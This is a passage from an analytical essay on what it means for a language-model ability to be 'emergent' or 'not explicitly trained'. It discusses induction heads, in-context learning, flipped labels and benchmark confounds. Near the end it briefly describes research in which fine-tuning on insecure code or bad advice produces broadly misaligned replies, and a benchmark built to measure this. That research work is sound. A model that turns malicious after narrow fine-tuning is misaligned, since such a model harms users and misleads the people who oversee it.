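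Ronald and colleagues answer in part that the test should be how hard it is for the observer to connect the design with the behaviour, not the observer's first reaction, because people are easily surprised. Ronald and Sipper add that some surprise persists. They imagine an engineer who evolves a cleaning robot by selecting the programs that collect the most rubbish. The final robot picks up 72% of it, and the engineer, who can't explain how, remains amazed whenever she thinks about it. They call this "unsurprising surprise", because she used the method expecting it to produce something she couldn't explain. They accept that even this surprise may disappear after years of experience.

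This reply helps, but it still makes emergence depend on what people understand at a given time, which is a serious fault if the word is meant to describe the model. GPT-3 did not change when OpenAI's researchers discovered that it could program. A developer who trained an identical model today would expect it to write Python, so by this test its programming would no longer be emergent. The problem doesn't arise if the claim is only that the developers failed to foresee an ability, because that claim is about their expectations.

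The cleaning robot also shows that whether developers aimed at a result is independent of whether it surprises them. The engineer wanted a robot that collects rubbish and selected for exactly that. Ronald and Sipper note that designers of evolved robots usually state the selection criterion in L₂, the language of overall behaviour, and still call the result emergent. Similarly, developers who use reinforcement learning on correct answers can name an ability, reward it and measure it daily, and still be surprised when it works. The cookery company had never aimed at the mushrooms, but wasn't surprised by them.

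Ronald and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to claim surprise should write down their expectations before running the system. Forecasting competitions have done this for language models. According to CSET, forecasters in 2021 greatly underestimated how well models would do on certain tasks by 2022, but their forecasts in 2022 for the following year were much more accurate. Written forecasts can at least show whether the people who made them foresaw a result. Without them, people can too easily feel afterwards that they knew all along, or claim a surprise that nobody can check.

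### "Discovered, not designed"

Stepney and colleagues would define emergence by novelty instead of surprise. Roughly, a property is emergent if describing it takes concepts that the description of the parts doesn't contain. Unlike surprise, novelty in this sense doesn't depend on the observer, but it covers a great deal. On their account, a computer's memory is an emergent property of its logic gates, and the execution of any program is an emergent property of the flow of electrons.

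CSET reaches a similarly broad conclusion: "every ability and internal property that a neural network attains is emergent". Engineers design a car part by part, so they can explain what each part does and replace it. With a neural network, programmers specify how it learns from data, but not how it should produce a given result, so CSET describes what a new model can do as "discovered, not designed".

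Developers can aim for an ability without designing the mechanism that produces it. No engineer at OpenAI wrote the procedure that Codex uses to turn a docstring into a program, and nobody could have written it by hand as a list of 12 billion numbers. But OpenAI decided that Codex should write Python, gathered 159 gigabytes of Python code and tested the results. Similarly, a plant breeder who crosses apple trees and keeps the sweetest fruit is aiming for sweetness without designing any genes.

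If every ability of a neural network is emergent, then calling a particular ability emergent adds no information. Codex's ability to write Python would be emergent, and so would the cookery assistant's ability to write recipes. CSET more or less accepts this, remarking that examples of emergence are so common that the term often has limited usefulness. It quotes the philosopher Mark Bedau's description of emergence as "the rule rather than the exception".

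"Discovered" suggests that developers learn what a model can do only by testing it after training. This was largely true of GPT-3. It is less true of developers who choose the training mix by its effect on a benchmark, because they measure the ability before the final model exists. At the end, they discover only how strong the ability is.

Near the end of its explainer, CSET makes the narrower claim that language models sometimes have abilities "that their developers did not predict". Unlike the claim that every ability is emergent, this one might not hold for a given ability. For example, Anthropic's five-step scale is good evidence that the company had at least considered that a model might take complete control of a program, however likely it thought that was.

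## In-context learning under the three senses

In-context learning is the standard example of an ability that nobody trained for. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish", although the prompt doesn't state the task. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) use this example in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* and write that GPT-3 "was not explicitly pretrained to learn from examples". Yet their paper and others like it explain much of how pretraining produces the ability.

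### Lower loss on later tokens

Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways. In few-shot tests, they put several solved examples of a task in the prompt and count the model's correct answers to new questions. The other method compares how well the model predicts tokens late in a text with how well it predicts early ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) uses the second method, with a score equal to the difference between the average loss on the 50th token and on the 500th. Fifty tokens are usually enough to reveal the language and type of a document, so the score measures what the model gains from the context after that.

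In models with at least two layers, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the actual 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the actual 50th. The change caused a visible bump in the overall loss curve. Olsson and colleagues point out that learning arithmetic, by contrast, would have a microscopic effect on that curve.

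In the objective sense, in-context learning measured this way is trained for. The loss counts late tokens as well as early ones, so better use of the context lowers it. But the objective doesn't reward the score itself, because a model could widen the difference by getting worse at the 50th token, which would raise the loss. The score stayed at 0.4 nats for most of training even though predictions of the 50th token kept improving, so a constant score doesn't rule out further progress.

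### How an induction head works

Olsson and colleagues attribute the jump to induction heads. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which collect information from earlier positions in the text. An induction head completes repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, it makes B more likely the next time A appears. After the random words "lamp fish nine lamp", for example, it makes "fish" more likely to come next.

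| Position | Token | What a head in an earlier layer stores there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | Nothing |
| 2 | fish | The previous token was "lamp" |
| 3 | nine | The previous token was "fish" |
| 4 | lamp | The previous token was "nine" |

At position 4 the current token is "lamp". The induction head searches the stored information for a position whose previous token was "lamp", and finds position 2. It then copies the token at that position, "fish", by raising its score. If "fish" comes next, the same procedure leads to position 3 and predicts "nine". The model can therefore repeat a sequence that was not in its training data.

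An induction head normally uses the output of a head in an earlier layer, so a model needs at least two layers to form one. One-layer models never showed a sudden improvement in in-context learning during training, but they did when Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single head could do the work of both. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all their in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational.

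Copying also makes some predictions worse. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the words "Mrs Potter" appear after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley". The loss on "Potter" rose during the jump because the model had learned to expect "Dursley" again. The loss on the end of "the Dursleys" fell. Copying lowers the average loss because it helps more often than it hurts.

Later experiments removed induction heads from larger models. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), removing 50 of them from a Llama model lowered its probability of recalling the next item in a list from 0.98 to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that without induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial sequences only at chance level, although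 a 3-billion-parameter model still did somewhat better than chance. In both experiments the prompt contained the sequences the models had to learn, so the results provide little evidence about tasks whose answers are not in the prompt.

### Few-shot learning without copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether such tasks depend on copying. They trained two one-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one model, they left a token out of the loss if it and the token before it had already appeared together in the context. These tokens made up 31.7% of the text, so copying can often help with prediction.

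The text still contained every repetition, but predicting the repetitions no longer reduced the model's loss. After 5,000 updates, the ordinary model could continue a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, and the model with the masked loss 13.3%. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens masked at random, scored 93.5%. Copying therefore depends on what the loss rewards, not only on repetition in the text. However, the masking also discouraged copying, because after a token the model had already read, the loss counted only continuations that differed from the earlier ones. The result therefore combines the effect of discouraging copying with the effect of not rewarding it.

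Şahin and colleagues then gave both models 34 few-shot tasks that call for new answers, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". The masked model got 19.5% right on average and the ordinary model 20.6%. When none of the examples had the same answer as the test question, the masked model got 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. This comparison probably overstates the masked model's ability, since avoiding repetition helps when the right answer is never among the examples. The scores are also low, and the main results come from one training run for each model. Still, the masked model learned the few-shot tasks about as well as the ordinary one, even though it had largely lost the ability to copy.

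*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) offers a plausible explanation. It reports separate attention heads that copy whole words or concepts instead of single tokens. These heads are responsible for tasks such as translating a word, while the ordinary induction heads are vital for repeating nonsense.

The jump that Olsson and colleagues observed is therefore mostly evidence that training rewards copying. But the loss rewards other uses of context too. When Şahin and colleagues measured only tokens that copying couldn't predict, the masked model still predicted later tokens better than earlier ones, and its loss was lower than the ordinary model's.

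### Inferring the topic of a document

Xie and colleagues explain how the reward could extend to few-shot learning. They assume that every document has a hidden "concept", which is roughly its topic and format, and that this determines which tokens tend to follow which. A model that can work out the concept from the beginning of a document will predict the rest better. Its prediction is then an average over the possible concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

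$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

With two concepts, the integral is a sum of two terms. Suppose there are two kinds of biographical document. In the first kind, which makes up a fifth of the documents, the person's nationality follows "was" 80% of the time and their occupation follows it 20% of the time. In the second kind, these percentages are reversed. Each example in the prompt that gives a nationality is four times as likely in the first kind as in the second, so it multiplies the odds of the first kind by four.

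| Examples that give a nationality | Probability of the nationality concept | Probability of "Polish" after "Marie Curie was" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The model learned Marie Curie's nationality and occupation in training, and the examples in the prompt only indicate which of the two to give. Training rewards inferring this from the examples, because a model that always predicts the overall average has a loss of 0.63 nats on the choice between nationality and occupation, while one that has identified the concept has a loss of 0.50.

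Few-shot prompts, however, contain transitions that are rare in ordinary documents. A biography seldom moves straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that, as the number of examples grows, the model's answer still becomes the best possible one if the evidence within each example outweighs the confusion caused by these transitions. They assume that the model matches its training distribution exactly and that the training text includes the prompt's concept.

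The theory was tested on models trained on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. The models learned from examples in the prompt, and more or longer examples improved their accuracy. In-context learning failed when all the training documents came from a single concept, or when the transitions between tokens were random. It also failed on prompts from new concepts, so these models could select a familiar task but not learn a new one.

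A model's loss did not fully determine its in-context accuracy. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same loss on new documents, 1.33, and their in-context accuracies, 81.2% and 84.7%, differed by less than the margin of error. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, had a slightly higher loss, 1.35, but an accuracy of 95.8%. Training rewards inferring the concept of a natural document, and how well a model applies this to an artificial prompt depends partly on its architecture.

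### What the training text has to contain

The data sense concerns which features of the text teach models to use context. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) studied this with images of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight labelled characters, then a ninth for the model to label. A character had the same label throughout training, so the model could simply memorise it.

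In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character had appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could also look up its label there. Ordinary text is bursty too, since a rare name may appear many times in one article and in no others. To test for in-context learning, the researchers took two characters the model had never seen, randomly labeled them 0 and 1, and showed it four examples of each. With only two possible labels, guessing would be right half the time.

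Transformers did better on this test when more of the training sequences were bursty. With 90% bursty sequences, they also did better as the number of different characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each character rarer and harder to memorise. The ability appeared only when the training data had both burstiness and many characters. Giving each character several possible labels also helped, as long as its label stayed the same within a sequence.

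Under these conditions, models tended either to use the context or to memorise labels, but not both. They did both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in roughly the same proportions as words in natural languages. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) summarises later work as showing that without rare tokens, burstiness and variation within classes, in-context learning takes much more training to appear or doesn't appear at all.

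Chan and colleagues could not get recurrent networks to perform above chance, whereas Xie and colleagues' recurrent networks did better than transformers. This is probably because the tasks differed. Xie's models had to recognise one of five familiar patterns, while Chan's had to connect an unfamiliar image with an arbitrary label. Researchers call both in-context learning, but a model that can do one can't necessarily do the other.

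Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, studied real web text and proposed that models learn in-context learning from pairs of phrases in the same document that follow a similar pattern, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". To find such pairs, they updated GPT-2 on earlier phrases and measured whether it became better at predicting the end of a later one. They then replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random token, trained GPT-2 models of four sizes further on the altered text, and tested them on nine few-shot tasks, including changing the tense of verbs and copying.

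The damage cut the models' accuracy above chance by 51.1% on average. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens cut it by 1.5%. For the second-smallest model, the score fell from 34.8 points above chance to 16.7. The models had become worse at picking up a task from the prompt, but they still had the underlying skills. After fine-tuning on 128 examples of each task, they did about as well as models trained on the randomly damaged text. When the researchers left exact repetitions alone and damaged only the other parallel phrases, accuracy still fell by 37.9%, which agrees with the finding that few-shot learning requires more than copying.

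These models could already learn in context before the experiment, so it doesn't show that a model trained from scratch without parallel phrases would lack the ability. The random tokens also taught the models that parallels are unreliable, which is different from never encountering any. Chen and colleagues couldn't afford to train models from scratch, so they chose this method to make existing models unlearn the ability. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) comes closer to a from-scratch test for copying. The researchers generated training text, varying how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it, and trained a separate model for each combination.

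Web text contains some lists and quizzes that look just like few-shot prompts. Chen and colleagues think that these are uncommon and that looser parallels in the text account for most of in-context learning. If they are right, the text contains the same task mainly in other forms, which is still substantial exposure on the five-grade scale.

### Training on the task of learning from examples

The case for calling in-context learning untrained is strongest in the designer sense. Chan and colleagues say that neither the architecture nor the objective of a language model was designed to produce it. But developers noticed it early. Olsson and colleagues say that researchers had already observed it in GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, tested the model with worked examples of tasks such as addition and translation. It is therefore hard to accept Bommasani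 and colleagues' claim that nobody anticipated the ability in GPT-3, unless they meant how strong it would be.

*MetaICL* (2021) shows what training for it on purpose looks like. Its researchers collected a large number of tasks. In each training step, they picked one task and drew k + 1 examples from it, with k equal to 16, for instance. The model read the first k examples with their answers, then the last one without its answer, which it had to predict. Afterwards they tested it on tasks that had not been part of this training. The loss on a training example is

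$$-\ln p_\theta(y_{k+1} \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x_{k+1})$$

where each x is an input and each y its answer. This is the ordinary prediction loss, restricted to the final answer. If a web page happened to list 17 questions with their answers, pretraining would include the same term for the last answer. The difference is that in MetaICL people built every sequence so that the examples would help with the answer, while in pretraining such sequences occur because of how people write.

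Developers can explicitly train a model to do a task without specifying how it should do it, as when they train an image classifier to recognise tumours. Some researchers set a higher standard for explicit training, but it is too strict for deciding what a model was trained to do. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) reserves "meta-learning" for methods that specify how a model should use the examples, typically through a separate step in which it adapts to them. By that standard, even MetaICL leaves something implicit, because it gives the model the examples but no procedure for learning from them.

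The contrast is even less clear for commercial models. In instruction tuning, a form of post-training, developers train a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, and the training inputs can include worked examples. Google trained PaLM this way to produce Flan-PaLM. When the inputs include worked examples, developers are training the model for in-context learning in all three senses, and only the ability's first appearance in pretraining could have been unintended.

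### Following flipped labels

Flipped labels are a harder case. Suppose a prompt contains film reviews in which every favourable review is labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". A model that follows the examples should reverse the label on the next review too. Few people write like this, so it isn't obvious how a model could have learned to reverse labels during pretraining.

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested whether models follow examples with flipped labels, using 16 examples of each label. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that ignored the examples would keep its high score, one that guessed would get about 50%, and one that followed the examples would score below that. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, so it followed the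 flipped labels 77.5% of the time. The largest PaLM models also fell well below 50%, in one case to 31%. GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing, and other small models hardly changed their answers. Flan-PaLM didn't fall below the level of guessing at any size.

Later work supports the difference between large and small models, with some complications. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found that flipped labels affect larger models more, both with and without instruction tuning. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 92.5% of film reviews right after eight correct examples and 47.4%, close to guessing, after eight flipped ones. Eight examples may be too few, since Jerry Wei and colleagues used 32. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with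 little more than a billion parameters improved on flipped labels with more examples, though they may only have moved from the usual answers towards guessing. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models usually do significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones.

The argument that training rewards this behaviour starts from Xie's formula. Suppose a model allows for three kinds of labeller. A careful one gives the wrong label 5% of the time, a careless one 50% and a contrary one 95%. Before reading any examples, the model gives the careless labeller a probability of one in a thousand and the contrary one a probability of one in a million.

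| Flipped examples | Probability of careful labeller | Probability of careless labeller | Probability of contrary labeller | Probability of a flipped label next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 8 | Almost 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| 16 | Almost 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

With these invented figures, the model first treats the labels as uninformative, and only later as reversed. An ordinary model that guesses after eight examples and follows the flipped labels after 32 would fit this pattern. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers some support, reporting that a model needed substantially more examples to flip labels on financial news than to adopt a persona. A formula for how beliefs change with evidence predicted the probability of the flipped label with a correlation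 of 0.96 on data not used to fit it. If this is how models come to follow flipped labels, training rewards the general method of working out a writer's conventions. Predicting writers who reverse labels would bring very little reward on its own, because such writers are so rare.

Nobody seems to have counted flipped labels in a training corpus, so the evidence on exposure is indirect. Web text contains many words whose meaning depends on the document, such as "positive", which is often bad news in a medical test. In Chan's experiments, giving characters several possible labels strengthened in-context learning, so text of this kind could help. But exposure can't explain the effect of size, because all the PaLM models had the same training text and only the larger ones followed flipped labels.

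The remaining possibility is that the behaviour is a by-product of a more general ability to connect inputs with labels. Induction heads copy whatever followed a token earlier in the context, whether or not the pair makes sense. Chan and colleagues also tested their models on familiar characters with reassigned labels, and the models used these labels about as well as they used labels for unfamiliar characters. In the basic experiments, each character had kept the same label throughout training. The models had learned to look up labels in the context, and they still did so when those labels contradicted the ones they could have memorised.

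Flan-PaLM provides further evidence that following flipped labels can be separated from the general ability. Instruction tuning made PaLM better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6% for the smallest model, but worse at following flipped ones. A by-product should be removable without harming the ability that produced it. However, Jerry Wei and colleagues don't report whether the loss on ordinary text stayed the same, as it must for the behaviour to count as a by-product.

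The by-product explanation fits Chan's small models best, because their training text contained no reassigned labels. For large language models, the evidence favours a general ability that training rewards heavily and that also applies to flipped labels, which the text rarely or never contains. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to remove passages that reverse a word's usual meaning, train a new model, and test it on flipped labels. If the model still followed them, the behaviour would not depend on having read such passages.

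## Which sense makes a claim of emergence informative

The retraining experiment on flipped labels would be useful because either result is possible. Many claims of emergence can't be tested this way. The phrase "not explicitly trained" is most informative in the data sense, if the speaker also states what the training text did contain. The objective and designer senses are better suited to other purposes.

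### Three tests of an emergence claim

A claim that a model has an ability nobody trained it for is informative if the claim could be false, someone can check it, and it supports a prediction about other abilities or models.

The first test can be expressed in numbers. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, refer to a catalogue of 137 emergent abilities that Jason Wei and colleagues compiled. Suppose that a claim is true of a share s of them. Learning that it is true of an ability picked at random then conveys this many bits of information:

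$$I = -\log_2 s$$

A claim that is true of all 137 abilities conveys no information, while one that is true of ten conveys about 3.8 bits. A claim that is false of every ability is no more useful, because nobody could correctly make it.

| What "not trained for" means | Could it be false? | Can someone check it? | Does it support a prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective sense: the ability did not lower the loss | Yes, and it is false of most useful abilities | In small models, with effort | Yes, that removing the ability need not raise the loss |
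| Data sense: the text held nothing closer than a named grade of exposure | Yes, if the claim names a grade | Yes, with access to the text | Yes, about similar tasks and other models |
| Designer sense: the developers did not aim at the ability | Yes | By the developers, seldom by outsiders | About the developers more than the model |

In the objective sense, the claim that a behaviour was not explicitly trained is false of addition if the training text contains sums, but true of the malicious chat replies that followed fine-tuning on insecure code. Researchers can check the claim approximately in small models, as Şahin and colleagues did for copying, but outsiders can't check it for a commercial model. If the claim is true, developers should be able to remove the behaviour without raising the loss, and another network with the same loss might not have it.

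The objective sense is most useful for explaining what training does reward. It helps explain why GPT-4 decoded improbable messages badly, and it suggests why different models acquire skills in similar orders. Both explanations assume that training rewarded something. That makes them a good reason to study the loss, but they don't support calling an ability emergent.

In the data sense, a claim of emergence has to name a grade of exposure, such as "no three-digit sums in any form", because without one it would be false of every ability. A single invoice in the training text could refute that example. Anyone with the text can search it for counterexamples, and anyone who can also afford to train a model can remove the closest material and see whether the ability remains. Being able to check the claim in these ways is the strongest argument for this sense. The claim also supports predictions.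 If a model can add three-digit numbers after training only on one-digit sums and an explanation of carrying, it should manage four-digit numbers too, and so should other models of its size trained on the same text. If it fails completely at four digits, a leak of three-digit sums becomes a more likely explanation.

Claims of emergence in the designer sense can easily be false. Codex's ability to program, for example, was not emergent in this sense, because OpenAI was aiming at it. Developers can check such a claim against their plans and their records of how they chose the data, while outsiders mostly have to take their word for it. The claim is not very informative about the model, since two companies with different aims could train identical models. But developers who got an ability they weren't aiming at may have no safeguards for it, and their next model may well bring others. Anyone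 who oversees the company needs to know this, so the designer sense is the right one for questions about foresight and responsibility.

### What counts as more than learning?

Rogers and Luccioni consider it unproven that abilities emerge without relevant training data, and they don't think that an ability's growth with scale would prove it. If developers train a small model and a large one on questions similar to those in a test, the large model should do better simply because it has more capacity to learn from them. Its success on questions the small model can't answer is therefore no evidence that the ability was untrained.

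Rogers and Luccioni also consider a notion of emergence from the philosophy of science. A tornado, for example, consists of dust and debris but behaves unlike either, and people can understand it without particle physics. They accept that language models are emergent in this way, because nobody can yet explain what a model has encoded by examining its parameters, but add that the same is true of a simple network that classifies the sentiment of a text. The notion therefore doesn't single out any ability of a language model.

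Wei defines emergent abilities by how they grow with scale and draws three implications: researchers can't predict these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, the trainer doesn't explicitly specify them, and further scaling should produce more of them. The second implication is consistent with his view that next-word prediction is multi-task learning, but it doesn't follow from his definition. Developers could deliberately add a million exam questions to the training text, and the ability to answer them might still appear only in larger models. The second implication also doesn't distinguish emergent abilities from other abilities, since nobody specifies grammar in pretraining either.

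Krakauer and colleagues divide emergence claims into three kinds: sharp improvements with scale, abilities nobody specifically trained the model for, and internal "world models" that form during next-token prediction. They argue that the first two kinds rest on assumptions that nobody has conclusively verified. These are that the ability is new and general, does not depend on memorised text or other shortcuts, is absent from simpler models, and is unexpected given the training data and the size of the model. A developer's surprise is not enough to meet the last condition, because someone has to know what was in the data before calling an ability unexpected.

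Krakauer and colleagues doubt claims of emergence because of how models acquire structure. In what they call "knowledge-out" systems, simple parts that follow simple rules produce complex behaviour. Quartz, for example, becomes piezoelectric (it produces a voltage under pressure) when enough silicon and oxygen atoms bond, and nobody selected the atoms for this. "Knowledge-in" systems extract structure from a complex environment. Language models belong in this group because training adjusts every parameter to fit a huge body of text. They conclude that the more information about the world language contains, the weaker claims of emergence become. This is essentially an argument about the data sense of "not explicitly trained". If the text already explains how to add, for example, a model that learns to add has less to work out.

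A transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board, which is one candidate for the simplified internal representation that Krakauer and colleagues require. They remain cautious even about this case, because a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and the evidence that it caused the network's predictions was weak.

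This criterion is about how a model does something, and it doesn't settle whether training rewarded it. Knowing where the pieces are helps a model predict legal moves, so a representation of the board lowers the loss and is trained for in the objective sense. It could still be emergent by the standard of Krakauer and colleagues. Berti and colleagues adopt that standard and turn it into three questions researchers can investigate: whether a simple internal mechanism tracks the ability, whether changing the mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether the mechanism explains the behaviour without further detail about the parameters. A claim of emergence in this sense could pass all three tests of informativeness. But so far researchers have begun to gather the evidence for only a handful of abilities, and most of the 137 in the catalogue remain untested.

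### Giving every model the same practice

Comparisons between models also depend on how much each was trained on the task. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examined this for two benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions about many subjects) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems). They use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test during training. For example, developers might add questions and answers to the pretraining text, or choose the mix of sources by its effect on benchmark scores. The term applies even if the test questions themselves don't appear in the text.

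The researchers tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention such practices at about that time. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

A is a model's accuracy, C is the number of arithmetic operations in its pretraining, r is the accuracy of guessing, and ε is random noise. The constant c_e marks the point of emergence, below which more computing power does not improve accuracy, and α is the rate of improvement above it. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage for the same amount of computing power.

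They then fine-tuned all the models on the same material before testing them again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. To check the method, they also used only the older models, creating an artificial advantage by fine-tuning copies on the task.

| Comparison | Advantage on MMLU (points) | Advantage on GSM8K (points) |
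|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned older models over ordinary older ones | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after further fine-tuning of both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Giving all the models equal practice removed the newer models' advantage, just as it removed the advantage the researchers had created themselves. Much of the difference on MMLU came from the multiple-choice format. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities a model gave each answer as a continuation of the question, newer models no longer did significantly better. On the benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice.

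Practice also changed the scale at which the ability appeared. *Training on the Test Task* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that older models began to do better than chance on MMLU at about 10²² operations, roughly the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly the scale of a Pythia model with 410 million. Accuracy also became much easier to predict, with a straight line in log C explaining 95% of its variation, up from 63%. But a sharp improvement on MMLU remained under finer scoring with the Brier score, which takes the model's probabilities into account.

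The claim that only large models can answer these questions is therefore partly about what models know and partly about how much they have practiced the task. Small Pythia models seemed to lack the knowledge, but they mostly lacked the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because models can learn mathematics as well as a format from 600,000 worked problems. The result shows that older models could catch up with equal training, but not that they already had the ability.

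This view of emergence can also help with forecasting. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) fine-tunes models that cannot yet do a task from a few examples, and uses the results to predict when stronger models will be able to. The researchers fine-tuned models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters at several points in their training, and varied the amount of data for the smallest. If a claim of emergence states the amount of exposure, others can try to predict what more exposure or a larger model would do.

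### Abilities that depend on examples in the prompt

A prompt can also supply information about the task. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 22 tasks, with either five examples in the prompt or none. Earlier work had called 14 of the tasks emergent in GPT-3. For comparison, the researchers added GSM8K and seven other tasks from the same collection as the 14. When the prompt had no examples, in-context learning could not explain a model's success, so the researchers used those scores to measure what had really emerged.

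The largest GPT-3 model without instruction tuning scored above chance on 13 of the 22 tasks when it received no examples. Its performance on nine of these was predictable from the scores of smaller models, so only four were emergent by the usual definition. Two of the four were yes-or-no tasks on which it did less than five points better than guessing. The other two tested grammar with nonsense words and knowledge of Hinduism. The researchers examined 50 of the Hinduism questions and judged that a model could answer all of them from memory. They conclude that no emergent ability involving reasoning remains without in-context learning.

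A predictable ability can still be one that nobody aimed at or included in the training text, so Lu and colleagues' result doesn't show that models lack such abilities. One of the nine predictable tasks, Social IQA, asks questions such as why Carson was excited to wake up for school. The researchers judged that memory alone wouldn't be enough to answer any of the 50 questions they examined, and they classified the task as more than a test of grammar. GPT-3 still did better than chance without any examples. Lu and colleagues don't count this as emergent because the improvement with scale was predictable.

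Lu and colleagues also tested whether instruction tuning creates new abilities or makes in-context learning easier to use. They compared GPT-J, which had no instruction tuning but received examples, with Flan-T5-large, a much smaller model with instruction tuning and no examples. The two models differed on only five of 21 tasks in whether they did markedly better than chance. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning teaches models to convert instructions into a form that in-context learning can use, and leave the mechanism to future work. Their explanation may be right, but the overlap is weak evidence for it, because some tasks may be easier than others for any model.

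Lu and colleagues treat examples in the prompt as a kind of training, which overstates the contrast with an untrained ability. Five questions about everyday physics don't contain the physics needed for a sixth. As Xie and colleagues argued, examples mainly indicate which existing skill a model should use. Even if in-context learning explains a model's success on a task, it doesn't explain where the model got the skill. Lu and colleagues can't help explain this, because they assume that no test questions leaked into the training text beyond what the developers reported. They also claim that their findings extend to any model that hallucinates, regardless of size, which goes well beyond the models they tested, all from 2023 or earlier.

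The experiments show that an emergence claim should specify the prompt, because GPT-3 may be able to do a task when the prompt includes five examples but not without them. In that case, the claim should be that GPT-3 can do the task when shown examples.

### Trained on A, not on B, yet does B

An emergence claim is most informative when it states that a model was trained on A, was not trained on B, and can nevertheless do B. For addition, A might be one-digit sums and an explanation of carrying, and B might be three-digit sums. Describing A is as important as stating that the model was not trained on B, because readers cannot judge how far B is from A if they are told only that B was "not explicitly trained."

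*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses this form in a benchmark for emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning a model, for example on bad advice about one subject, the researchers remove every test question about a subject in the fine-tuning data and compare the model with the base model on the remaining questions. For two datasets that target a particular bad behaviour, they also leave that behaviour out of the overall score, since an increase would show only that the model had learned what it was taught. A is therefore the fine-tuning data, and B is misaligned behaviour outside its subjects. The separation is incomplete because the benchmark never removes questions in the category "other", even if the fine-tuning data contain such material.

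B is easy to define here because A is a small dataset that the researchers have in full. B is much harder to define for an ability that appears in a commercial model after pretraining and several rounds of post-training.

### Can models report on their own internal states?

A language model that talks about its feelings may just be imitating the people in its training text, who often talk about theirs. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore looked for reports that depend on what is happening inside the model. He works at Anthropic and could manipulate the internal activity of its Claude models.

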